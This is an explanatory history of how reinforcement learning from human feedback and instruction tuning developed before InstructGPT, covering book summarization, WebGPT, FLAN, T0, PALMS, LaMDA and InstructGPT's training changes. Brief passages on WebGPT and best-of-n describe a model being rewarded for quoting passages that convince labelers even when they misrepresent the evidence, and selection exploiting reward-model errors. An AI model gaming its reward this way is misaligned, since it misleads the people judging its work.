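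They therefore split the task into layers. A simple program cuts the book into passages of around 600 tokens, about 200 for an average book. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens, with its summaries of the preceding passages as context. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group, which gives about 20 summaries of longer stretches of the book. Two more rounds usually reduce these to a single summary. One model handles every layer because all the tasks have the same form.

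Labelers judge only one of these small tasks at a time, checking a summary against the text that the model received. In the upper layers, this text is made up of summaries, so a labeler can't see errors made lower down. For instance, in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal.

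The training was even closer to InstructGPT's than it had been for Reddit posts. Labelers wrote demonstrations specifically for this training, and the same group compared the model's outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and ran PPO with a KL penalty, collecting new data over several rounds.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book review site, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model received a 6, and more than 15 percent received a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events. At 175 billion parameters, the model trained with reinforcement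 learning was clearly better than one trained only on demonstrations, but the advantage was smaller at 6 billion.

In the book project, Wu and colleagues also ran part of the test missing from the earlier paper. They measured how useful demonstrations and comparisons each were for training, using a 6-billion-parameter model and only the lowest layer of the task. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then on 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each was significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

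Comparisons were also much faster to collect. A labeler took about six and a half minutes to read a passage and write a summary, but less than two minutes per comparison, because one reading served for three comparisons. At these speeds, 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons take about 1,400 hours, while 20,000 demonstrations take nearly 2,200. This is a good argument for InstructGPT's order of work, which uses demonstrations to bring the model to a reasonable level and then switches to comparisons. However, the experiment covered only one kind of task and one model size.

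Wu and colleagues reported that their last 175-billion-parameter model, trained with data from all layers, was noticeably worse than the one before it. They never found out why. The reward model's accuracy had not dropped much, but they had barely tuned the settings at this size because each run cost so much, and they could not rule out a programming error or bad luck. At some point, another model's summaries had begun to open too often with a character's name and the word "reflects", so they started each new round of reinforcement learning from the latest supervised model rather than from the previous round's result.

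They also found that a reward model trained to predict ratings from 1 to 7 was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons. This suggests that the choice between the two formats, on which earlier papers had disagreed, may not matter much once labelers are well trained.

By September 2021, outsiders knew that RLHF worked on the largest GPT-3 and that its advantage over imitation did not shrink as models grew. They also knew that a team with years of experience and OpenAI's computers could still get a bad training run without knowing why. The evidence again came from summarization, and OpenAI published samples from the models but did not release the models.

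### A text browser for GPT-3

In the third paper, *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The paper came out in December 2021, the month before OpenAI explained InstructGPT on its blog. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the task was closer than summarization to what users want from an assistant.

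GPT-3 can only read and write text, so the researchers built a text-based browser for it. At each step, the model receives the question, part of the current web page and a short record of its actions so far. It replies with a command, such as to search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page or quote a passage. The browser carries out the command and shows the model the new state. When the model ends the search or reaches a limit, it receives the question and all the passages it has quoted, and writes an answer that cites them.

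The references were mainly meant to help the labelers. Checking an arbitrary claim may take a lot of research, but most people can tell whether a quoted passage supports it. Nakano and colleagues admit that judging answers by their references also rewards the model for choosing passages that convince labelers, even if the passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

A pretrained model does not know the commands, so it had to learn them from demonstrations. Contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the browser, and the program recorded their actions as commands. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, at about 15 minutes each. Labelers then made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, at about 10 minutes each. The demonstrations and comparisons together took roughly 5,000 hours. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so the reward model largely reflects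 the judgments of a very small group. Labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, the same rate that the InstructGPT paper later reported.

Nakano and colleagues trained models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on the demonstrations with supervised learning, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They used the reward model for PPO with a KL penalty and for best-of-n sampling.

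The best WebGPT system was the 175-billion-parameter supervised model with best-of-64: it researched and answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked one answer. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. The best earlier system, by Krishna and colleagues, had reached 23 percent against Reddit answers, though with far less computing power.

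The 56 percent result is more informative, even though it is lower. The demonstrators had the same browser and much the same instructions as the model, and wrote in a similar style. Reddit users had written for a different purpose, sometimes with little effort, and labelers could probably often tell from the style which answer came from the model. To make the Reddit comparison fairer, the researchers removed the model's references and hired new contractors, whom they gave only brief instructions.

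A model that perfectly imitated the demonstrators would win about half of its comparisons with them. Winning 56 percent suggests that human feedback had taken the model slightly beyond imitation, though a model trained only to imitate could also win more than half by avoiding the demonstrators' occasional mistakes.

### Why best-of-n did better than PPO

Nakano and colleagues compared both uses of the reward model with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Labelers preferred best-of-64 to the supervised model 68 percent of the time, but preferred PPO to it only 58 percent of the time. Applying best-of-n to the PPO model's answers brought hardly any further gain. These results were evidence against the view that reinforcement learning is the essential part of RLHF.

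The WebGPT paper suggests several explanations for why best-of-n did better than PPO. Making 64 attempts uses far more computing power than making one, which may be an advantage in itself. The web is also unpredictable, and a model can't know in advance whether a link leads to a useful page. With best-of-n, the model can follow many paths and the reward model chooses among the finished answers, while a model trained with PPO has to commit to one path. The second explanation applies much less to an assistant that answers directly from what it learned in pretraining.

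The comparisons may also have favored best-of-n. Most of the answers that labelers had judged came from supervised models, with or without best-of-n, so the reward model had been trained on the kind of text that best-of-n selects from. PPO changes the model and can lead it to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is where over-optimization begins. PPO also has many settings to tune, while best-of-n has only n. And because PPO makes a model's outputs more alike, choosing among 64 of them gains little, which helps explain why combining PPO with best-of-n failed.

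Best-of-n can over-optimize too, and Nakano and colleagues had a neat way to check for it. They trained a second reward model, called the validation model, on a separate part of the data. The original reward model picks the answer, and the validation model scores the pick. For a given question, they drew N answers and sorted them by the original model's score, from the lowest to the highest. If best-of-n picks from a random group of n of these answers, the answer in place i wins with probability

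$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n},$$

which is the share of all such groups in which it has the highest original score. Multiplying each answer's validation score by its $w_i$ and adding up the results gives the expected validation score of best-of-n.

Suppose the original model ranks four answers from worst to best, and their validation scores in that order are 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. A single random answer has an expected score of 0.45. With best-of-2, the second, third and fourth answers are chosen in one, two and three of the six possible pairs, so the expected score is 0.62. With best-of-3 it is 0.60, and with best-of-4 it drops to 0.50, because the answer the original model ranks highest is now always chosen. In the experiment, the estimate predicted human preferences well for every n up to 64. The researchers expected it to become too optimistic at some larger n, when the selection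 would start to exploit the validation model's errors as well.

Nakano and colleagues also warn that some of PPO's apparent benefit can come from comparing it with a poorly tuned supervised model. They first saw a larger gap between the two, but much of it disappeared when they more carefully chose the supervised model's number of training passes and its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The warning applies to any comparison between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning, including those in the two summarization papers.

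For a commercial service, the amount of computation each method needs matters as much as the quality of its answers. Best-of-64 multiplies the computation for every answer by 64 for as long as the service runs. PPO needs a lot of computation once, during training, and afterwards each answer takes the same amount as before. The WebGPT experiments found a benefit from PPO when best-of-n wasn't used, which is the normal situation for a company with many customers. But a reader in December 2021 would have had good reason to start with best-of-n, because it is simpler and can't damage the model.

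### What a reader could have built by the end of 2021

An engineer at another company with a large pretrained model, a budget for a few dozen contractors and these three papers could have carried out all of InstructGPT's steps for any single task on which people can judge the results. The papers give the order of the training steps, the loss and the penalty, and the learning rates and batch sizes that had worked for various sizes of model. They also explain how to choose labelers, how long the judgments take and how many are enough for a useful reward model. WebGPT added 19,578 public comparisons of answers to questions. The engineer would still have had to write most of the software for training large models with PPO, and would probably have had some failed runs.

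In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues pointed towards a general assistant when they wrote that their method would suit any task where people can compare outputs, such as dialogue and question answering. They also suggested asking labelers for high-quality demonstrations, and training on feedback from many tasks together to get more out of each judgment.

None of these papers showed that this last idea works, however. Each reward model was trained to score a single kind of output, and one that had to score poems, computer code and business letters on the same scale might need far more comparisons, or might fail. The engineer would also have had to guess which requests to train on. The papers used posts and questions from Reddit and passages from books, but there was no public collection of what people would ask a general assistant to do. The instructions for labelers covered good summaries and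 well-supported answers but gave little guidance on requests that are vague, harmful or impossible to fulfill.

None of the three papers measured whether training with human feedback made a model worse at other tasks, such as translation, or tried to prevent such losses by mixing in pretraining text. These losses would be a problem for a general assistant, though not for a model that only summarizes posts. It was also unclear how large the reward model should be. WebGPT used one as large as the language model, so following its example with a 175-billion-parameter model would have required a second network of that size. Ouyang and colleagues later used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters.

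OpenAI had given one public sign that it had already overcome the first of these problems. In an appendix, Nakano and colleagues mention that they made some of their questions from the answers of an "instruction-following model", and a footnote links to the page for the Instruct models on OpenAI's API. Anyone could see from the API that a single model could follow many kinds of instructions. OpenAI had used only supervised fine-tuning to train the first of the Instruct models, though a reader of the three papers would naturally have assumed that it had used comparisons and PPO.

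## 2021 and 2022: instruction tuning without reinforcement learning

In 2021 three groups outside OpenAI published ways to train a single language model to follow many different instructions. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning, and they needed few new human-written answers because they rephrased existing datasets as instructions. This method, called instruction tuning, is supervised fine-tuning, like the first step of InstructGPT, but on dozens of tasks at once.

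### Turning a dataset into instructions

Language researchers had built hundreds of public datasets for training and testing specialized systems. A sentiment dataset might consist of thousands of film reviews, each labeled 1 for positive or 0 for negative. It contains no instructions, because a system that only classifies reviews doesn't need any. To use the dataset for instruction tuning, researchers write a template, a short text with gaps that a program fills with the review and its label.

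Suppose one row of the dataset has the review "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch" and the label 1. Two templates turn this row into two training examples:

| Template | What the model receives | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a review | "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch." Is this movie review positive or negative? | Positive |
| Write a review | Write a positive movie review. | The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch. |

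The model trains on these examples as it would on any other demonstrations. The program converts the rest of the reviews the same way, so a few sentences of human writing can produce tens of thousands of demonstrations. Datasets of translations, trivia questions or news summaries have their own templates.

To test whether a model has learned to follow instructions in general, researchers group the datasets by type of task, leave a whole group out of training, and test the model on that group. Testing on a new dataset is not enough, because a model trained on restaurant reviews may do well on film reviews simply from practice at judging sentiment. If it has never trained on a sentiment task, it has to work out what to do from the instruction, helped by whatever it learned in pretraining.

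### Natural Instructions

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, started from the instructions that researchers had written for the paid online workers who create many language datasets. These instructions explain what to write and what to avoid. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, collected them from the makers of nine datasets and split them into their smallest steps. One dataset might yield separate tasks for writing a question, answering it and inventing a wrong answer. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. The team put every instruction into the same format, with a definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples with reasons.

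They then trained BART, a 140-million-parameter model, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12, scoring the answers with a version of ROUGE. BART scored 32 when it was given the instructions in both training and testing, and 13 when it was given only the inputs and outputs. GPT-3, without further training, scored 24 with the same instructions, although it is more than a thousand times as large.

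The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker than it looks. Removing the bad examples from the instructions raised GPT-3's score to 44, but BART's only to 35. The 12 test tasks also came from the same six categories as the training tasks, so BART had been trained on similar tasks. When Mishra and colleagues held out every task that involved writing questions from training, BART scored 17 on those tasks and GPT-3 scored 33. The GPT-3 model they used, "davinci-instruct", was apparently one that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions.

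The comparison of BART with itself is better evidence. Training on more tasks improved its performance on unseen tasks, but only when it received the instructions. It still scored far below versions of BART trained directly on each test task, which averaged 66. The team released the dataset and code, and a model of this size was cheap to train.

### FLAN

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tried instruction tuning on a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters, nearly as large as GPT-3. The pretrained model had much the same difficulty with instructions as GPT-3. When they asked it to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

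The researchers sorted 62 public datasets into 12 groups and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a review instead of classifying one. For questions with a fixed set of answers, they listed the options after the instruction, because the model might otherwise divide its probability among many ways of saying "yes" and appear to prefer "no". They used at most 30,000 examples from any dataset. Tuning the model, which they called FLAN, took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own processors and used fewer than 2 percent as many training steps as pretraining.

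Their test was stricter than the main one for Natural Instructions. For each group of tasks they wanted to test, they tuned a separate copy of the model on the other groups, leaving out any that were too similar. For instance, when they tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they also left out the datasets about whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The table gives some of the zero-shot results, meaning that the models received only a request and no solved examples. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates. All scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is measured in BLEU.

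| Test | Pretrained model | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| The same, with deliberately difficult examples (ANLI, round 3) | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
| Multiple-choice science questions (OpenBookQA) | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 51.0 | 71.6 | 92.6 |
| Translation from French to English | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| Choosing the right ending for a story (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 |
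| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

FLAN did better than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For this count, Wei and colleagues chose the template that worked best on a separate set of examples, which slightly favors FLAN. On ten datasets, FLAN beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given solved examples.

On sentiment classification, the pretrained model did no better than guessing with no examples, but with five solved examples it scored 92.3 percent, almost exactly the same as FLAN. This suggests that the pretrained model could already classify sentiment and that tuning mainly helped it identify the task. OpenAI gave a similar account of InstructGPT.

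Instruction tuning did not help on every task. FLAN beat the pretrained model on three of seven tests of common sense and of identifying what a pronoun refers to. In these tests the model only has to finish a sentence, which pretraining already teaches.

The researchers also tested whether the instructions themselves mattered, since training on many tasks might have been enough. They tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs labeled with the dataset's name. Given normal instructions on four held-out groups of tasks, these models averaged 37.3 and 46.6, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Training on more groups of tasks also generally improved the results, and the improvement had not leveled off at seven groups, the most they tried in this experiment.

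Google released code for loading the FLAN data, but not the tuned model. A competitor with a large pretrained model could therefore repeat the tuning in a few days. Groups without a large model needed to know whether the tuning worked on smaller ones.

### T0 and the size of the model

Wei and colleagues found that FLAN's instruction tuning helped only their larger models. It clearly improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up all the capacity of a small model, while a larger one has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

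A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported the opposite for small models in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They belonged to BigScience, an open research project that involved the company Hugging Face and many universities. They tuned the 3-billion-parameter and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, which Google had already released, and both improved on held-out tasks. The tuned 11-billion-parameter model is called T0.

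The set-up otherwise resembled Google's. The team trained and tested on 62 datasets covering 12 types of task. They kept four types out of the training: whether one sentence follows from another, what a pronoun refers to, which sense of a word is meant, and how a passage continues. They tested a single model on all four, while Google had tuned a new copy for each group of tasks it held out. They also avoided training T0 on any dataset that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3.

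T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about one sixteenth of the parameters. The comparison probably favored GPT-3, because Sanh and colleagues used T0's median score over all their prompts, while the published GPT-3 scores came from a single prompt per dataset. When they tried ten differently worded prompts on GPT-3 for one of the datasets, nine gave results close to guessing. On the six datasets used to test both T0 and FLAN, T0 did better on two, about as well on two and worse on two, although FLAN was more than ten times as large.

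The BigScience team had two explanations for why their small models improved and Google's did not. The first was that T5 had been trained to fill in missing words before it was trained to continue text, and earlier research had found filling in missing words to be a very effective form of pretraining. The second was that their templates were more varied. An open call had brought in 36 contributors from 24 institutions, who wrote in whatever style they liked. For a dataset of paired questions from Quora, one template has an administrator of the site ask whether two posts can be merged. Training on more templates per dataset made T0 better and usually less sensitive to wording, while Google had found almost no benefit from extra templates. No experiment separated the two explanations, so FLAN's threshold may be due more to Google's models and templates than to size.

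Anyone could download the tuned T0 models, the templates and the tool for writing them. The full collection had 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. This gave outsiders an instruction-following model they could run, inspect and train further on their own machines, three months before OpenAI explained how it had made InstructGPT.

Sanh and colleagues describe FLAN as concurrent work with largely the same method, and the two papers came out too close together for either to have copied the other's experiments. This is good evidence of independent discovery. If Google had published nothing, the method would have become public about a month later. All these researchers knew GPT-3 and compared their models with it, so they depended on OpenAI for the idea that a large model can respond to a written request, but they did not need any description of InstructGPT's training.

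### Larger collections in 2022

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extended the earlier Natural Instructions from 61 tasks to more than 1,600. Mishra's three co-authors from 2021 also took part in the new project, which included people from 21 institutions, from Stanford and Microsoft Research to technical colleges in India. The paper appeared in April 2022, a month after the full InstructGPT paper, but it continued a line of work that had already been public for a year.

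In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (October 2022), Chung, Hou and colleagues at Google trained PaLM, a pretrained model with 540 billion parameters, on about 1,800 tasks, including those from FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions. The tuned model, Flan-PaLM, scored 9.4 points higher than PaLM on average. It reached 75.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with five solved examples in each prompt. Google did not release Flan-PaLM, but it released smaller T5 models with the same kind of tuning.

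By then, any of these groups could have read OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, so the later papers are weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. They do show that a company with a very large model could improve it substantially through instruction tuning, using only supervised training and mostly public data.

### Requests without a right answer

The tests for FLAN and T0 used datasets that researchers had built with correct answers or reference texts, so that a program could score a model's output. But a request to an assistant for a wedding speech or advice about a difficult colleague has countless good answers, and a program can't reliably identify them by comparing words with a reference.

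Many of the answers in the training examples were also a single word, a name or a choice from a list, and both teams shortened any answer longer than 256 tokens to that length. Google trained FLAN on summarization but did not test it on that task, because most of the source texts were too long for the model's input.

In a later version of their paper, Wei and colleagues added examples of open-ended writing, but they did not measure whether people liked such outputs. One example is a story about a carrot, which they chose from 16 sampled outputs because the model assigned it the highest probability. They also showed that FLAN failed at some simple requests. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish, and it couldn't return the second word of a sentence.

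Work published outside OpenAI had already shown how to train one model to follow instructions for tasks it had not been trained on. The instruction-tuning papers did not provide examples of the open-ended requests that users make, or evidence that a model tuned on academic datasets would handle such requests well. Ouyang and colleagues later tested this, and their labelers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN and T0 data.

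Two other projects did train models on open-ended text. The first came from OpenAI itself. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 80 questions with carefully written answers. They chose eight sensitive subjects, such as health, violence and political opinion, and wrote down how the model should respond to each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. A professional writer then wrote the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. Ten of the questions covered subjects GPT-3 had handled badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The other 70 were general, such as why San Francisco does not build more housing.

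Three people rated the models' answers to new questions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written each answer. The fine-tuned models did better than the originals at all eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest models improved most. Memorization alone does not explain the improvement, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among the 80 training questions. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia. This made its output somewhat less toxic, but training on the 80 answers reduced toxicity far more.

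Solaiman and Dennison also checked whether the largest model had lost other abilities, a check that OpenAI's summarization and web-browsing papers did not include. On 12 of 18 tests, including arithmetic and word puzzles, its accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the original model's, and on the rest it stayed within 3 points.

PALMS showed outsiders that a large model needs very few demonstrations to change how it answers open questions. They could test this on GPT-3 with their own demonstrations, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. However, OpenAI did not release the 70 general questions and their answers, because of its data policy. The study also measured agreement with a set of values, so it did not establish whether 80 examples would make a model more useful for everyday requests. Because the work was done at OpenAI, it is evidence of what was already public, but not of what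 researchers elsewhere would have found on their own.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google models for conversation, the largest with 137 billion parameters. FLAN started from a closely related pretrained model. To improve LaMDA, Google paid workers to hold 6,400 conversations with it, totaling 121,000 turns, on any topic they liked. Other workers then judged whether each reply was sensible, whether it was specific, and whether it was interesting.

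Several questions were necessary because a bad reply can easily satisfy any one of them. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" counts as sensible 70 percent of the time. If a user writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but fails on specificity because it would fit almost any conversation. Separately, workers from varied backgrounds labeled replies that broke any of a list of safety rules, for instance by making a harmful suggestion.

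Google used these judgments to train LaMDA to rate replies as well as write them. For each user message, the model drafts several replies, removes those it rates as unsafe, and sends the one it rates highest for quality. This is similar to WebGPT's best-of-n, except that LaMDA was trained on ratings rather than comparisons, and it involves no reinforcement learning. Workers also looked up factual claims with a search engine and other tools, and LaMDA learned to imitate them, much as WebGPT had learned from people using its browser.

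Making LaMDA larger improved the quality of its conversation but did much less for its safety or the accuracy of its claims. Training on human judgments improved all three, although LaMDA still did worse than the workers on safety and on supporting its claims with sources. Thoppilan and colleagues published these results in January 2022, the same month OpenAI described InstructGPT. Google must have started collecting the conversations well before then, so a second company was already training a very large model on human judgments of open-ended replies. But Google wanted a good conversation partner, and it tested LaMDA on chat and a few roles in education and recommendation, not on the wide range of writing and editing tasks that OpenAI's customers were sending to GPT-3.

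## January to March 2022: what InstructGPT took over and what was new

By the end of 2021, both halves of the InstructGPT method were public, but in separate papers. OpenAI's papers on single tasks described training on human comparisons, and the papers on instruction tuning described training one model for many instructions. Ouyang and colleagues combined the two for GPT-3. They write that their methodology "follows that of Ziegler et al. (2019) and Stiennon et al. (2020)" and describe their work as "a direct application of RLHF" to a broad range of language tasks.

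Outsiders may have had the details before the preprint of 4 March. According to AIwire's *Latest OpenAI GPT-3 Research Finds That Larger Models Not Always Best* (2022), OpenAI released a 68-page paper on 27 January, the day of its blog post.

### The pieces and their earlier sources

| Piece of the method | Earlier source | Change in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that contractors write for the training | Wu and colleagues, for book summaries | Many kinds of request |
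| Reward model with the pairwise loss | Christiano and colleagues for clips, Stiennon and colleagues for text | Labelers rank four to nine outputs, and all pairs from one prompt stay together in training |
| Size of the reward model | Nakano and colleagues, who made it as large as the language model | 6 billion parameters for every size of language model |
| PPO with a KL penalty | Ziegler and colleagues, who credit the penalty to Jaques and colleagues | A different weight on the penalty |
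| Separate network for the value function | Stiennon and colleagues | 6 billion parameters for every size of language model |
| Protection of the model's other abilities | None in the earlier papers on RLHF | Pretraining text mixed into PPO |
| One model for many instructions | Mishra, Wei, Sanh and their colleagues, without reinforcement learning | Prompts from customers instead of public datasets |
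| Close contact with labelers | Stiennon and colleagues | A screening test on sensitive content |
| Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the standard | Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic | Truthfulness measured in place of honesty |

In the last row, the researchers substituted truthfulness because they could check whether a statement was true, but not whether the model "believed" it. Of the technical changes, only the use of pretraining text has no counterpart in the earlier RLHF papers. The others adjust something already in those papers, mostly to save money or computing power.

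### Ranking up to nine outputs at once

Stiennon and colleagues had shown their labelers two summaries at a time, while InstructGPT's labelers saw four to nine outputs for the same prompt. They rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed.

A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The labeler needs to read the prompt only once for all of them. The 33,207 training prompts for the reward model must have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped the ties, compared with 64,832 pairs in the whole 2020 summarization dataset.

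But 36 pairs from one ranking carry much less information than 36 separate judgments. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds nothing new. Each of the nine outputs also appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the same output was used to update the reward model's parameters up to eight times in a single pass through the data. The model overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of those outputs and became worse at judging new ones.

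The remedy was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. For a prompt with $K$ outputs, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum \log \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in the ranking, $r_w$ is the score of the output that the labeler preferred, and $r_l$ is the score of the other one. This is the pairwise loss of 2017, averaged over the pairs from one prompt, so a prompt with nine outputs counts no more than a prompt with four. The reward model now makes one adjustment for the whole ranking. It also has to process each of the nine outputs only once, which takes far less computation than going through 36 pairs separately.

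Ouyang and colleagues report that this stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on comparisons it had not trained on. They still trained the model for only one pass, because further passes quickly made it worse. A competent team would probably have found the same remedy after seeing the problem, but by reading the paper it could avoid the failed runs.

### A small reward model for a large language model

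PPO training uses four networks: the language model being trained, a fixed copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. If each had 175 billion parameters, the total would be 700 billion. With a reward model and a value function of 6 billion each, the total falls to 362 billion.

The researchers tried reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could predict labelers' choices slightly better, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value function. The 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably across a wide range of settings, and in preliminary experiments they led to language models that were just as good. OpenAI then used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train language models of all three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters).

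A small reward model can be used to train a language model almost thirty times its size. This finding was useful to anyone with a limited budget, because readers of the earlier papers might well have concluded that the reward model had to grow with the language model.

In the main text of the InstructGPT paper, the reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model. But according to an appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned on nine public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". Other starting points gave similar results, so someone copying the method did not need to use the same one.

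### PPO-ptx and the alignment tax

The earlier RLHF papers had not measured whether training on human comparisons damages a model's other abilities. PPO training on customers' prompts made GPT-3 worse at translating from French and at answering questions about a passage. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. OpenAI worried that companies might prefer a model without this training if it did better on tasks they care about.

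InstructGPT's main version, PPO-ptx, counters the loss by continuing the original pretraining during PPO. It maximizes

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right].$$

The first bracket is the reward with the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, averaged over prompts $x$ and the model's answers $y$. In the added term, $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data and $\pi(z)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to it. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets this term's weight, and setting it to zero gives ordinary PPO.

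Suppose the pretraining text contains a French sentence followed by its English translation, and PPO has halved the probability of one of the English words. That word's log probability has dropped by 0.69, and the added term pushes it back up. The term trains the model to keep predicting text such as translations, recipes and news reports while PPO trains it to produce responses the labelers prefer.

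The effect appears in the scores of the models with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2), with solved examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP), with solved examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| The same, without solved examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English, with solved examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
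| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag), with solved examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of what PPO had lost, and it did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The exception is DROP without solved examples (third row), where the score fell by almost half and the pretraining text barely helped. The SFT model had already lost nearly as much, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of that drop. Given the DROP result, the abstract's phrase "minimal performance regressions" slightly understates the losses.

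A simpler remedy would have been to strengthen the KL penalty, which also keeps a model close to its starting point. The researchers tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring the distance from the original GPT-3. Even with the penalty at 100 times its usual weight, the model did not fully recover on SQuADv2 and DROP, and its reward fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining text with a weight $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored both scores on this model and reduced its reward only slightly.

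This is probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. A strong penalty limits how much the model can change on those prompts, where OpenAI wanted it to change, and does not directly affect other kinds of text, which the pretraining text covers. The KL penalty was still necessary, since labelers gave poor ratings to models trained without it. They rated the models highest when the penalty's weight $\beta$ was between 0.01 and 0.02.

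Mixing in eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote during PPO doubled the training time. With only four, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. In early trials, using 32 seemed to improve labelers' ratings but took several times as long. The pretraining text includes toxic and false material, so mixing it in also brings back some of what OpenAI was trying to remove. The researchers suggest filtering the text.

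OpenAI describes PPO-ptx as "a simple algorithmic change", and that seems right, because most engineers who saw a model forget what it had learned would think of training it on the old material again. The measurements were harder to obtain. A company that had read only the earlier papers would not have known about this forgetting until its customers complained, and might then have spent weeks adjusting the KL penalty.

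### Prompts from contractors and customers

Contractors and customers contributed very different shares of the prompts at each step:

| Training step | Prompts by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

Nearly 90% of the demonstration prompts therefore came from OpenAI's own contractors. The contractors made up some of these prompts themselves, with instructions to keep the tasks varied. They based others on applications for API access, which a separate contractor had first rewritten as vague, general tasks to protect the applicants.

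For another kind of prompt, a contractor wrote one instruction with several worked cases, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by some tweets and their sentiments. A program then made a training example from each tweet, with that tweet as the question and others as solved examples. The 11,295 prompts therefore contain far fewer than 11,295 separate instructions.

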